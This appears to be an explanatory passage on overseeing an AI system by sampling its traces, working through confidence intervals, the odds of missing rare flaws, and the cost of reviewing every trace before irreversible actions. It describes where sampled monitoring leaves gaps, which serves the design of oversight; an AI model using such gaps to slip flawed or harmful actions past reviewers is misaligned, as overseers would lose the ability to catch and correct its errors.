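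A sample is useful because the company can learn from it about the traces it didn't check. Suppose the company checks 500 traces, reviews the alarms and confirms five flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the share of traces with a flaw that this process can find is then about 0.3% to 2.3%. That is precise enough to notice if a new version of the system is much worse, and the company can use it to decide whether checking every trace would be worth the money. A sample can also lead to a repair if many flaws have the same cause. If the company finds one trace in which the system misreads the signature rule, that may be enough to correct the instructions for all later invoices.

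Checking only a sample of traces can easily miss rare flaws. If one trace in 1,000 is flawed, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no flawed traces.

Sampling is unsuitable when a single missed error could be disastrous, such as a fatal drug dose or the deletion of a company's only records. An observer that catches 90% of flaws but reads only 5% of traces has a 4.5% chance of stopping any particular fatal error. Even if it read every trace, it would miss ten of the company's 100 flaws. If each of those cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $10 million, so paying people $250,000 to review everything would clearly be worthwhile. A company with a mixture of tasks can check every trace that leads to an irreversible action before the action is taken, and sample the rest.
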